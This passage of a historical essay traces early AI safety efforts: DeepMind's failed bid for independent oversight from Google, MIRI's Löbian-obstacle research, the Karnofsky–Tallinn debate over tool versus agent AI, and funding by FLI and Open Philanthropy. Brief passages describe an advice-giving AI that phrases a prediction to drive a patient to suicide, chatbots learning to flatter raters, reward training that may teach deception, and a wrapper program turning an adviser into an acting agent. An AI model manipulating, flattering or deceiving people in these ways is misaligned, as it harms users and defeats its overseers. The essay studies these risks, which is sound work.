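On paper this was a remarkable concession from a public company, but the control applied only to AGI, and somebody would first have to decide that a particular system counted as AGI. The agreement would not cover the increasingly capable systems built in the years before that point. Outsiders also could not judge how well the board worked, because Google did not publish the names of its members.

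### The ethics board meets at SpaceX

The board met in 2015, apparently for the only time, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, were among the outsiders who heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a laboratory founded as a rival to DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

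Musk was already sceptical in 2014, when he wrote in a comment that the leading AI companies "believe that they can shape and control the digital superintelligences", and that this remained to be seen (quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*). His chief of staff later told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk left the meeting convinced that Google did not intend to let the board limit its power.

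Both complaints may be fair. Hassabis needed outsiders who understood AGI, took it seriously in 2015 and had enough standing to resist Google. There were very few such people, and several were rich enough to start their own laboratory. An academic board would have been less likely to compete with DeepMind, but Google could have ignored it more easily.

### Project Mario

The founders then spent several years trying to win legal independence from Google, an effort that Mallaby's book calls Project Mario. They saw their first chance in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind became an Alphabet subsidiary alongside Google. This gave it some distance from Google's managers, but Alphabet still owned all of it and so could appoint and dismiss its leaders.

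By 2017 DeepMind's leaders had told their staff about a more ambitious plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. They called the new body a "global interest company". Google would remain a funder and customer, but independent people would have a say over the most sensitive technology.

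This plan depended on Google's goodwill, but the company's leadership was changing, and an understanding with Larry Page meant little once someone else was in charge. In Mallaby's account, Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, had a better idea of what AI might become, but they were no longer active enough in the company to help much. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google from 2015, was more interested in AI's nearer-term uses, and he and Hassabis were at odds in about 2017.

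DeepMind also had very little bargaining power. Its accounts show a loss of about £470 million in 2018, and the next year its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt. Almost all its income came from other Alphabet companies. The founders could threaten to leave and take some researchers with them, but they would have had to leave behind the computers, the code and the name. Meanwhile AI was becoming more important to Google's business, so with each year of negotiation Google had more to lose by granting DeepMind independence.

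According to Mallaby, Suleyman was the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He left for a policy job at Google in December 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021 and that Hassabis told the staff. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind did try independent oversight once, on a smaller scale. In 2016 it appointed outside reviewers for its health business, which handled British hospital records, and they published reports criticising the company. Their work ended after Google announced in 2018 that it was taking over the business. In 2017 DeepMind also set up a research group called Ethics & Society, which International Business Times reported would study privacy, the economic effects of automation and the management of AI risks. The group could publish research, but it had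 no power over what DeepMind built.

Hassabis stayed at Google throughout. In 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, he took charge of the combined lab. His choices suggest he thought he could do more for safety by running Google's AI research than by holding out for a contract that Google would not sign. He may well be right, but the safeguard then depends on him keeping his job and his views.

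### What a place at the frontier was worth

Legg argued in 2023 that DeepMind had made the subject more respectable. AGI had been a fringe term, and the company had talked openly about its dangers, published papers on safety and hired people to work on it. The effect is hard to measure, but the claim is plausible. Graduate students had better reasons to take the risk seriously if they heard about it from the makers of AlphaGo than if they read about it on a mailing list. DeepMind also trained people who became important elsewhere, such as Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

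Legg also had a technical reason for doing safety and capability research together. He told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that containing or limiting a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, so the system would have to be deeply ethical from the start. Yudkowsky had reached almost the same conclusion in 2001. Legg said the language models of 2023 answered like a person blurting out the first thing that comes to mind. He wanted an AI that would list its options, predict the consequences of each and judge them by ethical principles that society had chosen, while people checked its reasoning. An AI that reasoned badly or misunderstood the world could not do this, so a profoundly ethical AI also had to be very capable.

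Patel replied that the AI would also have read Mao and would understand Maoist ethics just as well, and asked what would make it follow one set of principles instead of another. Legg said that people would have to specify the principles and keep checking that the AI followed them. When Patel suggested that simply rewarding good behaviour might train the system to deceive, Legg agreed that this approach had some dangers. He described the goal more clearly than how to reach it. His view also makes the two kinds of research very hard to separate, because almost any improvement in reasoning would count as a contribution to safety.

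On DeepMind's own podcast, Hassabis discussed what to do as AGI came close. Developers would pause while the best scientists and mathematicians assembled, like the Avengers, to prove things about the systems. This is close to the compromise that Yvain had suggested to Yudkowsky in 2008. Such a plan requires the developer to be at the frontier, because others won't stop for one that is behind.

It also needs a comfortable lead and the authority to stop. DeepMind lost its lead and never gained that authority. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged its laboratories to speed up. In 2011, Legg had thought that too few people were aware of the risk, but he warned that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic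 and start an arms race.

The single team Hassabis had hoped for is now less likely than ever, partly because DeepMind trained so many people who could start another. Fortune (2026) reports that a wave of prominent researchers has left for rival companies, adding to a perception that DeepMind is struggling. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, started one of the rivals, Ineffable Intelligence. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, nearly twice what Google had paid for DeepMind.

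## The move to safety mathematics at MIRI, 2011–2013

While DeepMind was hiring people to build an AGI, the Singularity Institute was narrowing its work to safety theory. In April 2011 the institute still promised on its website a later research phase devoted to designing AGI. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August, contains no such phase. The institute's main aim was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory.

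At the time, the institute spent much of its effort on other things. It ran the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people and was just becoming profitable. It also ran courses in rationality, which it hoped to hand over to another organisation, and supported LessWrong, a website on the same subject with over 100,000 visitors a month. Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and would return to Friendly AI research when he finished them.

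The plan also lists what the institute would do if its donations rose permanently by $500,000, which was close to its whole budget for 2009. It would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people who had done very well in mathematics or programming competitions. It would also offer large prizes for solving important problems, invite professors to spend sabbaticals there, and hold workshops. None of the money would pay programmers to build an AI, although the institute had been paying for work on OpenCog three years earlier.

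### Karnofsky, Tallinn and the "Google Maps AGI"

The institute's most persistent outside critic was Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and helped to run GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar. GiveWell (2010) had taken the risks of AI seriously but did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and the emails the two men exchanged over the next six weeks.

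Tallinn thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of people dying in an AGI disaster, and he compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that nobody knew whether there was a bomb or what it looked like, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought the institute was too early, as if it were designing Facebook before anyone had invented the computer. He expected that long before AGI, narrower AI tools would be able to redo the institute's work much faster.

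They disagreed most about what an AGI would be like. Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car. Such an AGI would take a goal from its user, predict the results of many possible actions, and report the best plan. It would not need to act in the world or rewrite its own code.

Tallinn pointed out that a short "master program" could turn this adviser into something very dangerous. The program might repeatedly query the adviser for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that writing such a program was probably easy, but he thought people wouldn't let an AGI act until they were very confident that it was safe. He worried more about a greedy owner who would ask the AGI for superweapons and have no use for a theory of Friendliness.

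Both men were partly right. The chatbots that companies released in 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected. But within about three years companies were also selling agents based on the same kind of model. These agents are much like Tallinn's master program, because a fairly simple program repeatedly prompts the model for the next action and then carries it out. Companies built them because they are useful, and did not wait for a theory of safety.

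Tallinn eventually summed up Karnofsky's view as near-certainty that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the chance of all three being true at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent. Even if each were independent and 80 percent likely, the chance of all three would be only about half. But Karnofsky's argument did not depend on all three being true, because he thought narrower AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

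### GiveWell's 2012 review

A year later GiveWell still declined to recommend the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why, and argued that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of human extinction at all, would increase it.

He asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a Friendly AI and proved it safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He thought switching it on would still have a more than 90 percent chance of leading to disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, as saying that after decades of practice, cryptographers still found mistakes in their security proofs or in the definitions of security that the proofs relied on.

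Karnofsky wanted AI to be built as a tool rather than an agent. Both would calculate which action best achieves some goal, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool. A tool AGI would let people inspect its reasoning and test their ideas about Friendliness before they built an agent. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed this possibility.

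Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. Combined with his estimate for the checked proof, this implies a less than 1 percent chance that the institute would build a Friendly AI that was both needed and safe. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

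He was not impressed by the organisation either. It published little for its size, had few impressive endorsements, and had produced nothing that would test whether its staff were as rational as they seemed to believe, such as a commercial product. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about extinction to save their money for better opportunities.

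### The institute's replies

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into safe mathematics. No system can examine every possible action, so it needs some way of deciding which plans to consider. People also often can't check the result. For example, doctors may have to trust an AI's prediction that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

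He gave a LessWrong reader's example of how an AI could do harm through advice alone. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. The AI only gives advice, but it chooses its words for their effect on the patient. Developers have since seen a much milder version of this problem in chatbots, which learn to flatter users because people rate flattering answers highly.

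Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious solution. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed them, and neither had Demis Hassabis. A lot of software, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares in microseconds, acts without asking anyone. He argued that even if a tool was the best choice, experts in Friendly AI would have to establish that and design the tool.

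He then asked how Karnofsky could know beforehand that 100 careful experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. This is a fair question, but Karnofsky could doubt the experts without assuming infinite complexity, because they would have only one attempt and people rarely get anything so complicated right the first time.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. This is a good argument against relying on tools, but it applies equally to the institute's own theory, which the seventh team could also ignore.

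Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about the organisation. It had won court judgments against two former employees for the theft but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. He said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because a serious Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need mathematicians it had not yet found.

### One kind of work instead of three

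In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That spring it announced that it had narrowed its work from three activities to research alone (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University, which ran courses on new technology in Silicon Valley, had acquired the Summit, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training. MIRI also cut its public outreach, because groups at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match, were starting to do the same work.

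MIRI then had to choose between writing clearer explanations of existing ideas, studying strategy, and working on Friendly AI itself. It chose the Friendly AI problems that it could already state as mathematics. It put off questions that were still too confusing to state precisely, such as how to work out what people value.

MIRI argued that good strategists were rare, whereas a small mathematics workshop cost only about $5,000. Mathematicians could also enjoy a clear problem without believing that AI might kill everyone. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. This suggests that mathematics was cheap and easy to share, but it doesn't show that mathematics would do the most to prevent a disaster. MIRI hoped that the philosophical questions would become mathematical in time, as questions about probability and information had.

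### Can an AI trust its successor?

One of the main problems MIRI worked on was the "Löbian obstacle", named after the logician Martin Löb. It concerns an AI that tries to replace itself with a better version.

Suppose the AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. It designs a more intelligent successor that will also act only on proofs in T. The AI can't check each of its successor's future actions, because the successor will think of things that it can't. It needs a general argument:

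1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

This looks reasonable to anyone who trusts T. But the AI has to prove each step in T, and it can't prove the second one.

Löb showed in 1955 that if a formal system T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Let P be "releasing this virus is safe". If T proved that P is true whenever T proves it, T would also prove that releasing the virus is safe, even if the virus would kill everyone.

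His argument uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L means. T also proves that it proves L, since it can express and verify its own proofs, so T proves P. This argument works inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". This is L itself, so T proves L and therefore, by the earlier argument, P.

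The AI can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses T and it uses a stronger system, made of T and an extra axiom stating that T's proofs are true. But the successor's own replacement must then use a system weaker than T. An AI that starts with 100 levels of extra axioms can approve only 100 replacements in a row. Each new version can prove less than the one before, even though the AI is supposed to be improving itself.

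Yudkowsky wanted proofs because mistakes would accumulate as an AI rewrote itself. If each rewrite had an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals would survive 500 rewrites would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

In November 2012 a workshop of four people made progress on a related difficulty. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth without contradiction, because it could then express "this sentence is false". The participants used probabilities instead. Suppose a system has to assign a probability to the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 50 percent". If it assigned 40 percent, it could deduce that the sentence was true and should have 100 percent. If it assigned 60 percent, it could deduce that the sentence was false and should have 0. It therefore has to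 assign exactly 50 percent. This causes no contradiction because the system can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly, so it can't tell whether the sentence is true.

The workshop participants proved that suitable probabilities exist, but they did not show how a real computer could find them, and the result alone did not let an AI trust its successor. Today's language models don't prove that their actions are safe, so Löb's theorem does not stop a company from using one model to help build the next. But MIRI's underlying question of how to trust a successor still applies, because nobody can guarantee that the next model will have the goals its makers want.

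*Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that MIRI had made progress in many areas and recruited two researchers through its workshops. It set a goal of raising $1.7 million that year. But MIRI had found that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops, so it planned to hold more workshops for people who already knew the research well. This weakened its earlier argument that a capable mathematician could quickly join in.

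### Who would use the theory

MIRI had not given up the idea of building a superintelligence. Its formal purpose in 2013 was to do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals.

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their plans with Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI intended to build its own Friendly AI or publish results for others. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said another group could build the AI, but that group would have to have been far more careful from the start than any existing project.

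Muehlhauser had more modest hopes. Earlier that year he had written that a nonprofit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He also told Karnofsky that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow AI programs. Companies later took a fairly similar route. If he was right, MIRI's theory would probably not fit the design of the first AGI.

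Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be part of the design from the beginning. He thought the more technical safety work people did, the later a developer could add the results. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could safely include a vision system based on a neural network. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, because vision produces beliefs, and false beliefs lead to failed predictions that the rest of the system can detect. He was much more worried about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI, because observing the world does not correct a bad goal in the same way.

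For example, an AI might make people happy only because it wants them to smile. It could pass 10,000 tests, then become powerful enough to cover the universe with smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought that an AI with such a crude goal would be too badly designed to become that powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smile, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

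Steinhardt also expected that, well before AI surpassed humans, people would have strong incentives to work on giving it the right goals. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Less than four years later, Amodei was one of the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who taught agents goals from human preferences. Their work was much simpler than what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it supports Steinhardt's view of the incentives.

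MIRI (2014) summarised other disagreements from the meeting. Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest safety problems could wait until advanced AI tools could help solve them, while Yudkowsky feared that there would be too little time by then. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky thought it was hard, and that MIRI would need to solve 50 to 80 percent of a problem before it could give the rest to academics.

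### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai agreed that an AGI would probably be catastrophic if the takeoff was fast, and he thought the safety problems were even harder than Yudkowsky did. In 2013 he argued that MIRI's mathematics might make matters worse. Since problems in Friendly AI are closely connected to problems in AGI, interesting papers would attract people who liked the technical problems and did not care about safety, and they would attract others. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was doing harm.

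Muehlhauser had said even Yudkowsky would not seriously attempt a Friendly AI if the evidence showed it was likely to go badly wrong. But Dai was more worried about people MIRI did not control. Muehlhauser acknowledged the concern and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person. Dai returned to the question in 2025.

Muehlhauser also asked whether an AI with 120 points of safety effort would be better than one with 40. Dai was not sure, because an AI indifferent to people might kill them, but one whose designers nearly succeeded might keep people alive and make them suffer, since its goals would involve people. This is also an objection to Shane Legg's aim of making the first AGI as safe as possible, since partial success could be worse than complete failure. Muehlhauser accepted that the danger needed more study, but argued that doing the research was the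 best way to find out how large it was and which results MIRI should keep secret.

Dai preferred to enhance human intelligence before attempting a Friendly AI. Smarter people might solve philosophical problems that nobody could solve in 2013, though they might also build an AGI sooner. Since 2002 Yudkowsky had welcomed research on intelligence enhancement, but he doubted there was enough money or time for it.

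By early 2024 Yudkowsky had come to accept Dai's order. MIRI reported that he and Nate Soares, who had led the organisation after Muehlhauser, believed that people should not attempt technical alignment with their current abilities. They wanted to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them, and have the smarter people solve alignment. But the old objection about time had become stronger. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI, which is too short for a genetically enhanced baby to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan therefore depends on stopping AI development first.

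### From private research to public campaigning

In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme that relied more on engineering. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten people, mostly software engineers, over the next two years, and expected its budget to rise from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It hoped a suitable project would one day build an AGI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger from AI. Such a project would need trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and the ability to keep its results from spreading, which MIRI called "research closure". MIRI did not think any existing project met all its conditions.

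In November 2018 MIRI applied a similar rule to itself and decided to withhold new results unless it had a particular reason to publish them. It feared that a better understanding of intelligent systems would help others build them faster, much as Dai had warned five years before. It also wanted its researchers to follow their ideas without worrying whether they were safe to share, and to spend less time writing for outsiders. But by keeping its results secret, MIRI lost much of the contact with academics that had been one reason it chose mathematics, and donors had to take the value of its work largely on trust.

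In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Most of the work was private, so other researchers could learn much less from its failure than if the project had been open.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained in January 2024 why policy and communication would now probably come before research. MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make enough progress in time, and GPT-4's abilities had made some of its staff even more pessimistic. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. *TIME* had published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended,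 majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the participants how likely they thought doom was.

Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to halt AI yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt it later.

Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought that in the longer run MIRI had a greater comparative advantage in research, especially technical work that could help regulators. MIRI had used the same argument in 2013, when it chose to work on mathematics and left public outreach to the universities.

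## Paying for safety research without building AI, 2012–2017

When MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013, it left the work to university groups. The best known was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study the largest dangers facing humanity. FHI had no plan to build an AI. Donors who worried about AI could fund groups like FHI, or they could put money into an organisation that was building AI and hope to influence it, and between 2012 and 2017 a few did both.

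### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty and mostly produced papers, books and advice. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about an intelligence explosion to many readers outside transhumanist mailing lists, including Elon Musk, who recommended the book publicly. Stuart Armstrong's research at FHI included ways to give an AI human values that people have only partly defined, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

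Because FHI had no AI of its own to protect or sell, it could easily work with groups that disagreed about building AI, as Armstrong did with DeepMind and MIRI. But Legg's objection to safety work without a concrete design applied to FHI as much as to MIRI. FHI also depended on its university. By FHI's account, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and FHI closed in 2024.

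### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity that Jaan Tallinn co-founded in 2014, set out to interest the people who were building AI. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it brought leading researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and safety researchers. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), it kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. These rules probably made the discussions franker.

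Tallinn helped to pay for the meeting (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). FHI helped to organise it and wrote its technical agenda (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Bostrom spoke about safety research for superintelligence.

After the conference, FLI published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders signed it, along with research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Few researchers could object to the letter's mild wording, which did not require them to believe in a hard takeoff, so a signature was weak evidence that the signatory shared Bostrom's fears. But the letter made safety a respectable subject, which MIRI had failed to do in more than a decade.

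Musk responded by promising FLI $10 million for research. Most of it was for technical work, and the rest was for subjects such as economics, law and policy, according to an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015).

### What Musk's money paid for

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for grants, and in July 2015 it chose 37. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* put the planned awards at about $7 million, with another $4 million reserved for whatever areas later looked most promising. FLI's later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the first round, an average of about $176,000 per project.

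The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Oxford University predicted in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The field was so small that a share of £1 million could do this. At the other end, the forecasting project AI Impacts received $49,310, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected to help pay for one part-time researcher. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein also won a grant, and Ramana Kumar received money to program simple agents that get round the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor.

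Several projects tried to teach machines what people want. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, received $342,727 for this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. Owain Evans, at Oxford, worked on a problem with programs that infer people's preferences from their choices. These programs usually assume that people choose what is best for them, but people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly.

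Suppose that finishing a report today would take a worker 10 units of effort, and finishing it tomorrow would take 15 because of the rush. A worker who gives tomorrow's effort only half its weight compares 10 with 7.5 and puts the job off. A program that assumes perfect rationality would infer that the worker likes to finish in a rush, so an AI that relied on it would leave everything until the last minute. A program that allows for procrastination can infer that the worker would be better off finishing today. But both explanations fit this one choice, so the program needs more evidence, such as whether the worker ever volunteers for an early deadline. Evans planned to compare the programs' conclusions with people's own judgements about their preferences, and to ask whether this method could capture all of human values.

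Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied what a system should do in a situation its designers never imagined. For example, a medical program designed to recognise five diseases may be used on a patient with a sixth. Its probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so it may give pneumonia 70 percent because the other four fit even worse, and confidently choose the wrong treatment. Dietterich wanted a system to detect that the case was unlike those it was designed for, rule out actions that might be unsafe, and then choose the best remaining action or ask a person for help.

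This would be useful in any hospital or self-driving car, which is partly why it appealed to mainstream researchers. It would do less to prevent the danger that worried Bostrom, because a superintelligence with bad goals might understand its situation perfectly well.

### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy, the funder that GiveWell had created with the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had severely criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy had made AI one of its priorities in March 2015. It thought machines could plausibly match people at a wide range of mental tasks within the century, which would bring very large benefits but also a risk of deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents.

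Musk had limited this round of his gift to $6 million, which FLI had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects could use only the first year's money, so FLI could not spend the whole sum if it funded many of them. Open Philanthropy paid for projects that did not fit this schedule, persuaded others to spread their budgets over three years, and covered all the proposals that the reviewers considered strongest. About eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed.

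After eighteen months, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and probably would not have happened without the grants. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway.

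Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe what they already planned to do as safety work. Any donor who pays researchers to change subjects runs this risk, but FLI's small grants increased it. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, possibly because of the small budgets. The winning projects also included relatively little deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and was then transforming AI.

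Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought the results justified Open Philanthropy's money but was less sure they justified his time. The grant probably added little to the competition's wider effect on opinion, because Musk's money would have paid for most of the competition anyway.

### A doubtful grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI much more closely. In 2016 it asked for MIRI's best results from the previous eighteen months and received five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that take too much computation to check. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should assign a 10 percent probability to it being 7.

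Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt read the papers as technical advisers. Seven professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, except for a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on proofs about proofs, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had spent roughly $2.5 million over the same eighteen months, though not all of it on these five results.

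The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious than their doubts about quality. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world enormously) within twenty years. MIRI justified its work solely as a way to prevent a disaster, so even brilliant mathematics would not have answered this objection.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was true, their reaction was weak evidence about the work. But the prediction also left donors with no practical way to tell whether MIRI was succeeding. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic, which gave Open Philanthropy some reason to doubt its own verdict.

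Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It wanted to support an unusual approach that might prove valuable, and to reward MIRI for describing the problem of giving AI good values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else took an interest. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of that problem. The grant was still MIRI's largest to date (MIRI 2016).

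In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty by one outstanding machine learning researcher. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one now looked less like a strong endorsement.

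In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 and said it saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before. By then MIRI was keeping much of its research private.

### Vicarious

Good Ventures had already invested in building AI. In August 2012, three months after Karnofsky's critical review of the Singularity Institute, it led a $15 million investment in Vicarious, a California company that wanted to build AI on the principles of the human brain. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Good Ventures, joined the company's board. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund also invested.

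Neither donor described this as an attempt to make AI safer from the inside when announcing it. Moskovitz told Good Ventures (2012) that the technology could improve all lives and revolutionise every industry. Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation and was engaged to him, said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". Her remark resembles the race argument, but she did not mention an accident, a superintelligence or any safety research. The stated purpose was for people who shared the donors' values to develop useful AI. Any profits would go to the foundation.

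The company said it would put social good ahead of investors' returns, and its co-founder Scott Phoenix discussed the risks of AGI in an interview with Metis Strategy. A sympathetic board member could appeal to these statements, but they did not commit the company to any particular precaution.

The investment frightened some readers of LessWrong. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, one imagined that it would prompt $450 million of similar projects over ten years, paying for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. Another replied that AI already employed perhaps 10,000 researchers. On those figures, the new projects would add about 1.5 percent to a decade of work. A third called the comparison misleading because ordinary machine learning had little to do with AGI. But the great advances of the following years came largely from ordinary machine learning, which makes the investment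 look less important to the race.

A reader of the same website proposed a fund that would invest in safer AGI designs (*Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*). The Singularity Institute would rate the designs for safety, since investors would need some way to tell which were safer. But the institute had no tested method for doing this, and companies would have been reluctant to show it their code.

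Vicarious later raised more than $250 million from investors including Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. It worked mainly as a research laboratory before trying to sell robotics, and Moskovitz later recalled that the small revenue from robots made investors value it less. It never built an AGI. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, bought the business in 2022 through its robotics company Intrinsic.

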